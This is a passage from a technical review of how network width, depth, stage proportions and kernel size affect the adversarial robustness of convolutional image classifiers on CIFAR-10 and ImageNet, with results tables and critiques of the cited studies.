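| 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.1 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5-5-2 | 4.3 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10-10-4 | 17.1 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15-15-6 | 38.3 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20-20-8 | 68.1 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

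With the proportions fixed, each wider network was at least as robust as the one before, but the gains soon became tiny. The 5-5-2 network beat WRN-34-10 with less than a tenth as many weights.

The largest network in the table is WRN-34-R. Hanxun Huang and colleagues compared it with WRN-34-12, a standard network with nearly as many weights (66.5 million), under four training methods. Besides standard adversarial training and TRADES, they used MART, which puts extra weight on misclassified images, and a semi-supervised method with 500,000 additional images. At the best checkpoints, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

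| Training method | PGD, WRN-34-12 | PGD, WRN-34-R | AutoAttack, WRN-34-12 | AutoAttack, WRN-34-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.09% | 55.35% | 49.18% | 50.03% |
| TRADES | 56.01% | 57.66% | 51.83% | 53.46% |
| MART | 57.95% | 59.13% | 51.21% | 52.48% |
| With extra images | 65.56% | 66.51% | 60.96% | 61.56% |

WRN-34-R was ahead in every row, but with standard training its lead shrank from 2.26 points under PGD to 0.85 under AutoAttack. The stage-by-stage experiments used standard training and PGD alone, so they probably overstate how much a small last stage helps.

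WRN-34-R and WRN-34-12 have equal weight counts, but WRN-34-R does twice as much computation, about 19 billion multiplications per image against 9.6 billion, because its additional channels are in the early stages. Part of its lead may come from the extra computation rather than from a better arrangement of channels.

The new proportions did not prevent robust overfitting. In standard training, accuracy under AutoAttack fell between the best and last checkpoints by 3.3 points for WRN-34-R and 3.1 points for WRN-34-12. With the extra images, both networks lost less than 0.1 points.

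Narrowing the last stage to 40% of its width gave smaller gains in other designs. VGG-11, an older network without shortcut connections, improved from 39.84% to 40.65% accuracy under AutoAttack with 37% fewer weights. DenseNet-121 improved by only 0.2 points. The paper also reports a gain for a network found by automated search, but several of that network's figures, including the final AutoAttack results, are identical to those for DenseNet-121, which suggests a copying error.

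### Why the last stage might matter

Hanxun Huang and colleagues explain their results with the Lipschitz constant. For a convolutional network with random Gaussian weights, they derive an upper limit on it that is a product with one term per layer:

(m√(channels in) + (m − k + 1)√(channels out)) × σ

Here m is the side length of the feature map, k is the kernel size, and σ is the standard deviation of the weights. The limit generally grows with both depth and width.

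This formula doesn't explain why the last stage differs from the others. Cutting a stage's channels to 40% multiplies the term for nearly every layer in it by √0.4, or about 0.63, and each stage of WRN-34-10 has ten layers. The limit therefore falls by about the same factor whichever stage a designer narrows, yet narrowing the first two stages made the network less robust.

The stages do differ in measurements on trained networks. Hanxun Huang and colleagues attacked each test image with PGD and divided the change in the network's output by the largest change in any pixel value. Narrowing the last stage lowered this ratio for the whole network and raised perturbation stability. Narrowing the first stage lowered the ratio within that stage but not at the output. They suggest that the last stage has more influence because it is closest to the output, while the early stages need their capacity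 to learn the perturbed images.

The second stage fits this account less well. Narrowing that stage lowered the ratio at the output, but it also lowered stability and robust accuracy. A network whose output changes more slowly is evidently not always more robust. The ratio also depends on the scale of the outputs, as Wu and colleagues' loss gradients do.

### A larger search

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022; CVPR 2023), Shihua Huang, Lu and colleagues ran a much larger search. They started from WRN-28-10, which has four blocks per stage, and kept its 3×3 kernels. In one experiment they chose each stage's widening factor from 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 and 20, giving 512 networks. In another they chose each stage's number of blocks from 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 11, giving 343. They trained all the networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and measured robust accuracy with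 a 40-step C&W attack.

Total width correlated only weakly with robustness, with a Kendall's τ of 0.220. This statistic is the share of network pairs in which the wider network is more robust minus the share in which it is less robust. Ignoring ties, 0.220 means that the wider network was more robust in 61% of pairs. For depth, τ was 0.561, so the deeper network was more robust in 78% of pairs. This is a clear tendency, although Shihua Huang and colleagues say that neither width nor depth correlates substantially with robustness. Their description is fair for width.

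At any given amount of computation, robust accuracy varied considerably, so they looked at how the best networks distributed their blocks and channels. They grouped networks with the same total depth or width, took the most robust in each group and averaged the proportions:

- blocks per stage: 2 : 2 : 1
- widening factor per stage: 2 : 2.5 : 1

The worst networks had most of their blocks, or their largest widening factors, in the last stage. The two groups used different training losses and attacks but arrived at nearly the same width proportions, which are 2.5 : 2.5 : 1 in WRN-34-R. That agreement is the best evidence for a small last stage.

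A last stage with a small widening factor can still have many channels, because the factors multiply bases of 16, 32 and 64 channels in the three stages. Factors in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1 therefore give channels in the ratio 1 : 2.5 : 2, compared with 1 : 2 : 4 in a standard WideResNet.

Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness*, object to fixed proportions. Their program chose a different depth and width for each stage depending on the attack and the computing budget. Under AutoAttack it shrank the last stage more, and the first two less, than under weaker attacks. Since a defender can't choose the attack, the result under the stronger attack matters most, and it supports a small last stage. During the search, though, the program scored networks on just 256 images. Chance can easily shift accuracy by three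 points on a sample that small, so small differences between its designs may mean little.

### Trading width for depth at fixed computation

The two sets of proportions leave open how deep the network should be relative to its width. Shihua Huang and colleagues defined the depth share as

total blocks / (total blocks + total of the widening factors)

and varied it from 0.3 to almost 0.95 while holding the amount of computation constant. Robust accuracy rose until the share reached about 0.7, then fell rapidly. WRN-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that add up to 30, so its share is only 0.29. For WRN-70-16 it is 0.41.

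The share adds blocks to widening factors, which are different kinds of quantity, so 0.7 has no meaning beyond this family of networks. Within the family, it and the two sets of proportions determine a design. For a budget of 5 billion multiplications:

1. Try seven blocks in the last stage. The ratio 2 : 2 : 1 then gives 14, 14 and 7 blocks, 35 in all.
2. For a depth share of 0.7, the widening factors must add up to 35 × 3/7 = 15.
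3. Splitting 15 in the ratio 2 : 2.5 : 1 gives 5.5, 6.8 and 2.7, which round to 5, 7 and 3.
4. Multiplying by 16, 32 and 64 gives 80, 224 and 192 channels.
5. With ordinary WideResNet blocks, this network has 18.7 million weights and needs 5.1 billion multiplications per image, which is close to the target. Had it missed, the designer would start again with more or fewer blocks.

Shihua Huang and colleagues call this network WRN-A1. It needs about as much computation as WRN-28-10, but has half the weights and nearly three times as many blocks. They report that it was about as robust as WRN-34-R, which needs 3.8 times as much computation, and more robust than WRN-70-16, which needs about eight times as much. WRN-A1 and these two larger networks use the same kind of block, so comparing them isolates the effect of depth and width.

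Later work on ImageNet found similar results. *Robust Principles* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) calculated a network's width-to-depth ratio by dividing each stage's channels by its number of blocks and averaging over all stages but the last. Networks with a ratio between 7.5 and 13.5 did best, and training became unstable as the ratio approached zero. The ratio is 10.9 for WRN-A1 and 60 for WRN-28-10. *RobArch* (2023) also found that a much shallower last stage helped.

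### How much comes from the new block

Shihua Huang and colleagues also redesigned the residual block. Their version has a 3×3 layer between two 1×1 layers, splits the 3×3 layer into smaller connected parts, and rescales channels according to the input. RobustResNet-A1 combines this block with the depth and width of WRN-A1, and A2 to A4 apply the scaling rule at larger budgets. With TRADES training and averaged over three runs, the networks performed as follows:

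| Network | Weights | Multiplications | Natural accuracy, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | 5.2 billion | 84.62% | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 5.1 billion | 85.46% | 54.42% | 26.75% |
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 million | 9.6 billion | 84.93% | 51.97% | 25.47% |
| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0 million | 10.8 billion | 85.80% | 55.49% | 27.68% |
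| WRN-46-14 | 128 million | 18.6 billion | 85.22% | 52.63% | 26.28% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 19.1 billion | 85.80% | 53.23% | 26.31% |
| RobustResNet-A3 | 75.9 million | 19.9 billion | 86.79% | 55.84% | 28.48% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 38.8 billion | 85.51% | 52.80% | 26.12% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 39.4 billion | 87.10% | 56.29% | 29.00% |

These results are close to Hanxun Huang and colleagues' own TRADES figures for WRN-34-12 and WRN-34-R. They also allow a fairer comparison of WRN-34-R with WRN-46-14, which needs almost the same computation. WRN-34-R has about half the weights of WRN-46-14 but beat it by 0.60 points on CIFAR-10. Its lead over WRN-34-12 was more than twice as large, at 1.26 points, which suggests that much of that lead came from extra computation.

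The RobustResNets beat the standard networks of similar cost by 2.8 to 3.5 points on CIFAR-10, but this mixes two changes. Three networks with nearly equal computation show how much the block contributes:

| Network | Weights | Robust accuracy, C&W | Robust accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 54.52% | 56.78% |
| WRN-70-16's depth and width, new block | 270 million | 57.78% | 60.48% |
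| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 57.90% | 60.26% |

The new block alone added 3.26 points under C&W. Also changing the depth and width added another 0.12 points under C&W but lost 0.22 under PGD, so at this size the scaling rule cut the number of weights by almost half but made no clear difference to robustness.

The scaling rule matters more for ordinary blocks. Shihua Huang and colleagues report gains under AutoAttack of about 3 points for the new block alone, 2.5 for scaling alone and a little over 3.5 for both together. Independent gains would add up to about 5.5, so the two gains must partly overlap. One possible reason is that the new block has an extra layer, which already makes a network deeper.

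Better training also narrows A4's lead, from 3.5 points to about 1. Trained for 400 epochs with averaged weights and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, A4 reached 61.10% accuracy under AutoAttack. WRN-70-16 reached 60.07% in an earlier paper that introduced this use of CutMix.

### Why "wider is better" and "deep and narrow is better" can both hold

The two claims are based on different comparisons. Mądry and colleagues, and later Wu and colleagues, widened networks without removing layers, so the wider networks had more weights and did more computation. Shihua Huang and colleagues held computation constant, so they had to make wider networks shallower.

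Under that constraint, widening a network uses more of the budget than deepening it by the same factor. Quadrupling the budget allows either twice the width or four times the depth. If doubling the width adds one point of robust accuracy and quadrupling the depth adds two, both changes help, but depth is the better use of the budget.

The paper's own scaling rule makes networks wider as the budget grows. From A1 to A4, the number of blocks roughly doubles, the widening factors increase from 5-7-3 to 10-14-6, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack rises by 1.87 points. "Deep and narrow" is therefore advice about the proportion of depth to width, and a large network built by the rule is wider in every stage than a small one.

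Hanxun Huang and colleagues compared WRN-34-R with WRN-34-12 while holding the number of weights constant. WRN-34-R has a depth share of 0.24, lower than WRN-28-10's, so it is a wide, shallow network by the later standard. It did well for its number of weights because most of its width is in stages with few weights, but that width requires a lot of computation. A designer short of memory could therefore reasonably choose WRN-34-R, while one short of time could choose a different network.

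### Whether a fixed penalty weight held wide networks back

Shihua Huang and colleagues kept the TRADES penalty weight λ at 6 for every network. Given Wu and colleagues' results, this was probably too low for the wider networks in the search, which may have performed worse than they could have.

The likely size of this effect depends on the attack. Under C&W, the kind of attack used in the search, Wu and colleagues' WRN-34-10 gained only about half a point from a larger λ, far less than under PGD. But most of the 512 networks lie within about three points of one another, so even half a point matters, and retuning λ could raise the correlation between width and robustness above 0.220. The effect may also be larger at width factors of 16 and 20, which Wu and colleagues did not test with fixed λ.

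Under the C&W attack, RobustResNet-A1 beat WRN-28-10 by 5.1 points with standard adversarial training, but by only 2.6 with TRADES and 1.5 with MART. Standard adversarial training corresponds to λ = 1, which was too low for Wu and colleagues' wide networks. The larger gap with standard adversarial training is a further hint that WRN-28-10 needed a heavier penalty, although the three losses differ in other ways too.

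A larger λ probably wouldn't reverse the result. Scaling alone gained about 2.5 points under AutoAttack, and the deeper networks might also improve with a better λ. The stage proportions are less likely to depend on λ, because they come from comparisons between networks of equal total width or depth, and Hanxun Huang and colleagues found similar proportions with standard training. The depth share of 0.7 is the result most likely to depend on λ, since every step towards it trades width for depth. The best share might be lower if λ were tuned separately for each network.

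Hanxun Huang and colleagues present their redesign as an alternative to a heavier penalty. With the extra images, WRN-34-R reached 61.56% under AutoAttack, while a WRN-34-15 that Wu and colleagues trained with a larger λ reached 60.65%. The redesign and a larger λ could also work together, but neither study of stage proportions tuned λ for its redesigned networks.

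## Kernel size on small images

Shihua Huang and colleagues used 3×3 kernels in all the networks in their searches over depth and width. In an appendix to their paper, they tested whether larger kernels make an adversarially trained network more robust, and found no general benefit on small images.

### Sixty-four combinations

They gave each of the network's three stages 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 or 9×9 kernels, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 networks. They trained these on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet (ImageNet photographs reduced to 64×64 pixels), using the paper's standard settings of TRADES with λ = 6, 100 epochs and a budget of 8/255. The appendix presents the results as heat maps, whose colour scales give these approximate ranges of robust accuracy:

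| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 55.5–59.0% | 29.0–31.0% | 17.0–20.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.5–55.0% | 27.0–29.0% | 16.5–18.5% |
| C&W, 40 steps | 48.5–52.0% | 24.0–25.5% | 13.5–16.0% |
| AutoAttack | 47.0–50.5% | 23.0–24.6% | 12.0–14.0% |

The choice of kernels can therefore change robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 3.5 points, but larger kernels were not reliably better. Shihua Huang and colleagues draw no conclusion about which stages tolerate larger kernels, and they give rules for distributing depth and width but not kernel sizes.

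They changed only the kernel size, so neither the number of weights nor the amount of computation stayed fixed. Counting both for a WRN-28-10 shows how much they can vary:

| Kernel size by stage | Weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|
| 3-3-3 | 36.5 million | 5.2 billion |
| 9-3-3 | 49.6 million | 18.6 billion |
| 3-3-9 | 258 million | 19.4 billion |
| 9-9-9 | 326 million | 47.0 billion |

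The networks with larger kernels did not reliably perform better, even with up to nine times the weights and computation, which strengthens the case against large kernels at this image size. However, networks with larger kernels, like wider ones, may need a λ above 6.

The grid's accuracies are also lower than expected for a WRN-28-10 base network. Elsewhere in the paper, that network with 3×3 kernels has AutoAttack results above the top of the grid's scales on both CIFAR datasets. The grid probably used a smaller network or different settings, so its results are best compared only with one another.

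### The same kernel sizes with and without adversarial training

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *On the Interplay of Convolutional Padding and Adversarial Robustness*, tried the same four kernel sizes on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a much smaller network. Their main subject was padding, the border of extra cells (usually zeros) that keeps a feature map from shrinking when a filter passes over it. They trained each network ten times with FGSM at a budget of 8/255, and kept the checkpoint that did best against PGD, which guards against catastrophic overfitting. They also trained networks without adversarial examples. With zero padding, the averages were:

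| Kernel size | Natural accuracy, adversarial training | AutoAttack, adversarial training | Natural accuracy, ordinary training | AutoAttack, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 71.84% | 36.88% | 90.26% | 8.52% |
| 5×5 | 73.72% | 37.48% | 90.14% | 17.69% |
| 7×7 | 73.86% | 37.42% | 89.36% | 29.06% |
| 9×9 | 73.51% | 37.49% | 88.22% | 39.18% |

The two AutoAttack columns are not comparable. The normally trained networks had almost no robustness at a budget of 8/255, so the last column must use one of the paper's smaller budgets, such as 1/255.

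Enlarging the kernels from 3×3 to 9×9, which gives nine times as many weights, more than quadrupled robust accuracy with ordinary training but added only 0.6 points with adversarial training. That gain is about six of the 1,000 test images. Shihua Huang and colleagues also found little or no benefit with adversarial training. Their finding doesn't conflict with Gavrikov and Keuper's result for ordinary training, although Gavrikov and Keuper describe the two as contrary.

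### Enlarged images

Small images might be why large kernels don't help. In a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the last stage works on an 8×8 map, which is smaller than a 9×9 kernel. Shihua Huang and colleagues therefore enlarged the images to 64×64, 96×96 and 128×128 pixels and trained networks with one kernel size throughout.

Larger kernels began to help noticeably once images were enlarged to 128×128, especially on Tiny-ImageNet. But robust accuracy was consistently lower on the enlarged images than on smaller ones. The AutoAttack plot for CIFAR-10 extends down to about 38%, compared with about 47% for the worst network in the original grid. Shihua Huang and colleagues still prefer 3×3 kernels because enlarging the images reduces robustness more than the larger kernels improve it.

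Some of that loss of robustness is unavoidable. A CIFAR-10 image enlarged to 128×128 has 16 times as many colour values, and the attacker can change each one by the full budget. With bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels by averaging their neighbours, any allowed perturbation of the original image becomes an allowed perturbation of the enlarged one, and the attacker also gains perturbations that were not possible at the original size.

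The extra options may not explain the whole loss. Gavrikov and Keuper enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 48×48 for adversarially trained networks without padding. Robust accuracy under FAB fell from 35.93% to 28.00%, but natural accuracy, measured without an attack, also fell, from 67.40% to 47.80%. Enlarging the images evidently made them harder to learn under adversarial training.

Enlarging an image also adds no detail. Tests on enlarged images can show how a network responds to a different ratio of kernel to image, but not whether large kernels make good use of the fine textures and edges in a real high-resolution photograph. Large kernels may only restore the view that small kernels had on the original images. For images above 64×64, Shihua Huang and colleagues made filters near the start of the network move two cells at a time (a stride of two), which halved the map's width and height. Each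 cell of the map for a 128×128 CIFAR-10 image then corresponds to half an original pixel in each direction. At that scale, a 3×3 kernel spans only 1.5 original pixels in each direction, and a 7×7 kernel spans 3.5, close to the 3 that a 3×3 kernel spans on the original image.

A better test would compare kernel sizes at equal computation on photographs that really have 128×128 pixels of detail. At full ImageNet resolution, *RobArch* found higher robust accuracy with larger kernels, although the number of weights also grew.

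### How much of the map a kernel covers

When a kernel is large relative to its feature map, many of its weights fall on padding. Averaged over all positions on an 8×8 map, 48% of a 9×9 kernel's weights fall outside the map, compared with 16% of a 3×3 kernel's. On a 32×32 map, the shares are 13% and 4%. Large kernels should therefore be least useful in the last stage, where they also add the most weights.

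Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *As large as it gets*, let networks learn their own kernel sizes under ordinary training. Their method relies on the convolution theorem, by which a convolution is equivalent to splitting the map into waves of different frequencies, multiplying each wave by a number, and adding the waves up. A small auxiliary network takes a frequency as input and outputs its multiplier. The filter can be as large as the whole map without adding weights to learn, whereas the 64-network grid did not separate kernel size from the number of weights.

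The filters mostly stayed small. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, they barely exceeded 5×5. In a ResNet18, the main patterns in the first and last groups of layers fit within 3×3, while 19% of the filters in the middle group were larger, mostly 7×7. But some filters in MobileNet-v2 and ConvNeXt-tiny used all the available space. On ImageNet, most filters fit within about 9×9.

These results suggest that large kernels do little to improve ordinary accuracy on small images. They don't show what kernel sizes adversarial training would produce. Repeating the experiment with adversarial training would test this directly, because the filters could grow without adding weights.

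The share of the map that a kernel covers also can't fully explain the results on enlarged images. With the added stride, a 128×128 image produces maps of 64×64, 32×32 and 16×16 in the three stages, the same as a 64×64 image without the stride. Yet larger kernels began to help noticeably only at 128×128. Apart from the images themselves, the two cases differ in the first few layers, where the network with the added stride works at full resolution and then halves the map.

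### More weights and a larger area to attack

A larger kernel lets an attacker influence each output value through more positions in the incoming map, 81 for a 9×9 kernel compared with 9 for a 3×3 one. During an attack, the gradient for each input value also passes back through more weights. *RobArch* calls this a larger "attack area".

The size of the effect is easy to estimate for one untrained layer. With He initialization, the variance of the weights is 2/(k²c), where k is the kernel size and c the number of incoming channels. An attacker who moves every incoming value by ε in the worst direction can change the output by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is about

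1.1 × ε × k√c

Going from 3×3 to 9×9 kernels triples this estimate, because each weight is smaller but there are nine times as many. Training can reduce the effect by making the weights even smaller or by cancelling it in later layers, so the estimate doesn't show that a trained network with large kernels is easier to attack.

The added weights can also help, because they give the network more capacity to fit perturbed images. *RobArch* tried to separate the two effects on ImageNet with dilation, which spreads a kernel's weights apart. A 3×3 kernel that reads every second cell covers a 5×5 area with nine weights. Accuracy fell with dilation but rose with kernel size. *RobArch* hypothesizes that a larger receptive field helps the attacker, and that larger kernels improve robustness only because their extra capacity outweighs this harm.

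On CIFAR-10, adding capacity through larger kernels seems to help little. In Gavrikov and Keuper's test, larger kernels multiplied ResNet-20's weights by nine and added 0.6 points. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, raising the widening factor from 1 to 5 multiplied the weights by about 25 and added 6.6 points. The training methods and networks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that on images this small, weights are better spent on more channels than on larger kernels.

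### Frequencies and aliasing

Spatial frequency is how quickly a pattern repeats across an image. A pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel has the highest frequency, and a gradual change in brightness has a low one. Small filters separate frequencies poorly. Along one row of pixels, for example, a filter with three symmetric weights must have the weights ¼, ½ and ¼ to keep uniform brightness and remove the alternating pattern. These weights also halve the contrast of a pattern that repeats every four pixels. A filter with the five weights −⅛, ¼, ¾, ¼ and −⅛ removes the alternating pattern and leaves the four-pixel pattern unchanged.

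Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, linked this limitation to adversarial examples. They trained small convolutional networks, without adversarial training, on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, using kernels from 3×3 up to the full 32×32. Networks with smaller kernels learned patterns with a larger share of high frequencies, and adding layers strengthened the effect. For linear networks, they also proved that shrinking the kernels shifts the learned weights towards high frequencies. The proof uses the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a filter confined to a small area must respond to a broad range of frequencies.

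Changing the frequencies an attack uses doesn't necessarily make it less successful. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reported that PGD succeeded on 100% of images for networks with local kernels and for those with full-width kernels. But an attack that always succeeds can't reveal small differences between networks, and Gavrikov and Keuper found large differences at small budgets. *First line of defense* (2024) reports a related benefit from enlarging only the first layer's kernels. Kernels of 15×15 gave the best robustness at every attack strength tested, and also helped against stronger random noise.

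Adversarial training may already do much of what a large kernel does in an ordinary network. According to *High Frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer kernels, in which neighbouring weights tend to be similar. Smooth kernels respond less to rapidly alternating patterns. If adversarial training suppresses those patterns even with 3×3 kernels, larger kernels have less to improve. That would explain why kernel size mattered a lot in Gavrikov and Keuper's ordinary networks but little in their adversarially trained ones, though no experiment has tested this explanation directly.

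High frequencies cause a further problem when a network shrinks its feature maps. If a row of cells has the values +1, −1, +1, −1 and the next layer keeps every second one, only +1 and +1 remain, so the finest possible pattern now looks like uniform brightness. This is called aliasing, and it lets an attacker use a fine pattern to imitate a coarse feature. Filtering the map before shrinking it can prevent aliasing, and a larger filter can do so while losing less of the useful signal.

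*Multifaceted Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Novel Fourier Modules* (Grabinski, 2025) found that adversarially robust networks alias less than ordinary ones. It also linked aliasing to catastrophic overfitting in FGSM training, and used a measure of aliasing to decide when to stop training. The thesis presents two methods of downsampling feature maps that first remove the frequencies that would cause aliasing, and both made adversarial training more stable. This is evidence that aliasing matters in adversarial training, but it doesn't show that larger kernels are a good remedy, because both methods prevent aliasing at any kernel size.

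Aliasing could also have affected two of the results above. Dilation skips cells, as shrinking does, so a kernel that reads every second cell can't remove the alternating pattern without also removing uniform brightness. The loss of accuracy with dilation in *RobArch* may therefore come from poorer filtering rather than a larger receptive field. In the experiment on enlarged images, Shihua Huang and colleagues added a stride above 64×64, which created another point where aliasing could occur, and larger kernels could have filtered the map better there. Repeating the 128×128 runs with alias-free shrinking would show whether larger kernels still help without aliasing.

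## Kernel size, width and depth on ImageNet

Networks usually process ImageNet photographs at 224×224 pixels, so a 7×7 kernel covers far less of the picture than it does on CIFAR-10, where larger kernels added little robustness. The main study of kernel size at this resolution is *RobArch*, which adversarially trained more than 150 ImageNet networks, mostly variations on ResNet-50, and tried to keep them near ResNet-50's 26 million weights.

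ResNet-50 has four stages, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Each block has a 3×3 layer between two 1×1 layers, which mix channels but read only one position at a time. A stem precedes the first stage. It consists of a 7×7 layer followed by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The stem shrinks a 224×224 photograph to a 56×56 map, and by the last stage the map is 7×7.

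### Screening designs with single-step training

Multi-step training of so many networks would have taken too long, so the team explored designs with the single-step recipe of Wong and colleagues, which takes 15 epochs, or under 13 hours for a ResNet-50. They trained with a perturbation budget of 5/255 and tested with ten-step PGD on the whole validation set, mainly at 4/255. They used multi-step training and AutoAttack only for the best designs.

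This plan works only if both kinds of training rank designs in the same order. With single-step training, the team measured robust accuracies of 30.43% for ResNet-50, 36.61% for an intermediate version and 39.88% for RobArch-S, their final small network. With multi-step training, the accuracies were 39.66%, 45.67% and 48.19%, so the order was the same and the gaps were similar. But the closest two networks were more than three points apart after single-step training, and many of the single changes the team tested had smaller effects.

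Random variation between training runs is a smaller concern. In a follow-up by the same team, Peng and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and four improved versions three times each. The standard deviation of robust accuracy at 4/255 was between 0.10 and 0.31 points, so a one-point gap between two single-step runs is probably real, unless one of them collapsed. Unless stated otherwise, the robust accuracies in the next four subsections come from single-step training and ten-step PGD at 4/255.

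### Larger kernels add weights

The team replaced the 3×3 layers in every block with 5×5 and then 7×7 layers. The computation column is a count for 224×224 images, and the rest are the team's results:

| Kernel size | Weights | Multiplications per image | Natural accuracy | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 25.56 million | 4.1 billion | 56.09% | 42.66% | 30.43% | 12.61% |
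| 5×5 | 45.68 million | 7.4 billion | 56.73% | 44.55% | 32.77% | 14.62% |
| 7×7 | 75.86 million | 12.3 billion | 59.70% | 47.28% | 34.67% | 14.99% |

Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose by 4.24 points, but the number of weights and the computation tripled. *RobArch* acknowledges this and recommends larger kernels only as one way to make a network bigger.

Most of the new weights are also poorly placed. The last stage has the most channels, so it receives 31.5 million of the 50.3 million weights that 7×7 kernels add. On its 7×7 map, 43% of a 7×7 kernel's weights fall on padding, averaged over all positions. Studies on CIFAR-10 found that extra capacity helped least in the last stage. A network with large kernels only in its early stages might therefore do as well with far fewer weights, but the team did not try one.

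ResNet-50's 3×3 layers already give it a receptive field 267 pixels wide by the end of the third stage, which is wider than the image. Larger kernels therefore don't give the network access to new parts of the image, but they can give distant pixels more influence, since pixels at the edge of a receptive field usually have little.

### The same weights spent on depth or width

The team also trained standard networks with the same single-step recipe, which allows a comparison with other ways of enlarging or changing ResNet-50:

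| Network | Change from ResNet-50 | Weights | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 5×5 | Larger kernels | 46 million | 56.73% | 32.77% |
| ResNet-101 | More blocks | 45 million | 58.04% | 33.90% |
| ResNet-50, 7×7 | Larger kernels | 76 million | 59.70% | 34.67% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Twice the channels in 3×3 layers | 69 million | 60.66% | 34.10% |
| ResNet-152 | More blocks | 60 million | 61.55% | 35.85% |
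| ResNet-50, 5-8-13-1 | Blocks redistributed | 26 million | 57.35% | 33.33% |
| ResNet-50, SiLU | Smooth activation function | 26 million | 58.19% | 34.07% |

Adding blocks worked better than enlarging kernels. ResNet-101 beat the 5×5 network by 1.13 points with about the same number of weights, and ResNet-152 beat the 7×7 network by 1.18 points with 16 million fewer weights. Widening the network worked about as well as enlarging its kernels. The 7×7 network was 0.57 points ahead of WideResNet-50-2 at 4/255 but 0.38 points behind at 8/255, and it had 7 million more weights.

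Large kernels compare even less favorably with the changes in the last two rows. Moving blocks from the last stage to the earlier ones gained more than 5×5 kernels did, and so did replacing ReLU, which has a kink at zero, with the smooth function SiLU. Neither change added a meaningful number of weights, but moving the blocks does require more computation.

A second comparison starts from better networks. After choosing RobArch-S, the team enlarged it to about 46 million weights in three ways, called the deepest version RobArch-M, and then enlarged that to about 104 million:

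| Network | Weights | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-S | 26.1 million | 62.27% | 39.88% |
| with 5×5 kernels | 46.0 million | 63.82% | 41.00% |
| with more channels | 46.2 million | 63.52% | 41.43% |
| with more blocks (RobArch-M) | 45.9 million | 64.40% | 42.06% |
| RobArch-M with 7×7 kernels | 103.9 million | 64.08% | 40.70% |
| RobArch-M with more channels (RobArch-L) | 104.1 million | 66.08% | 43.81% |
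| RobArch-M with more channels and some more blocks | 104.1 million | 64.91% | 43.09% |

On RobArch-S, enlarging the kernels was the least effective way to use about 20 million extra weights, though it still helped. On RobArch-M, 7×7 kernels added 58 million weights and lowered robust accuracy by 1.36 points, while using the same number of weights for more channels raised it by 1.75. Plain ResNet-50 gained 4.24 points from 7×7 kernels, but that gain evidently depended on its having few blocks, a harsh stem and a ReLU activation, all of which RobArch-M improves on.

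These runs lasted only 15 epochs, and a network with large kernels may need longer to train. Multi-step training could settle the matter, but the team used it only on the winners of each comparison, all of which have 3×3 kernels in their blocks. The evidence on depth and width is better. Peng and colleagues measured an AutoAttack accuracy of 39.78% for ResNet-101 after multi-step training, while *RobArch* lists 38.14% for WideResNet-50-2, which has about 50% more weights.

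### Dilation

Dilation makes a kernel cover a larger area without adding weights. ResNet-50's robust accuracy fell from 30.43% to 28.38% when its 3×3 kernels were dilated to cover a 5×5 area, and to 27.97% when they were dilated to cover 7×7. Full 5×5 and 7×7 kernels reached 32.77% and 34.67%.

*RobArch* attributed the loss in robust accuracy to the larger receptive field, which it said helps the attacker, but the dilated networks' natural accuracy also fell, to 52.98% and 52.10%. Of the images it classified correctly without an attack, the standard network still classified 54.3% correctly under attack, compared with 53.6% and 53.7% for the dilated networks. Most of the loss in robust accuracy therefore came from poorer recognition of ordinary photographs, which fits the suspicion that dilated kernels filter badly. The dilated networks might still be slightly easier to attack, since the images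 they still recognise are probably the easier ones, which should survive attack more often.

Networks with 5×5 and 7×7 kernels kept 57.8% and 58.1% of their natural accuracy under attack. Their robustness rose by more than their higher natural accuracy explains, but they also had more weights.

### Small first-layer kernels and catastrophic overfitting

Kernel size can change in the stem at almost no cost in weights. The first layer reads only three colour channels, so it has 1,728 weights with 3×3 kernels and 15,552 with 9×9, in a network of more than 25 million. The results were dramatic:

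| Stem | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 kernels, max-pooling | 38.93% | 0.55% |
| 5×5 kernels, max-pooling | 59.59% | 0.09% |
| 7×7 kernels, max-pooling (standard) | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| 9×9 kernels, max-pooling | 55.75% | 31.19% |
| Separate 4×4 patches | 55.40% | 31.68% |
| Separate 2×2 patches | 56.38% | 31.91% |

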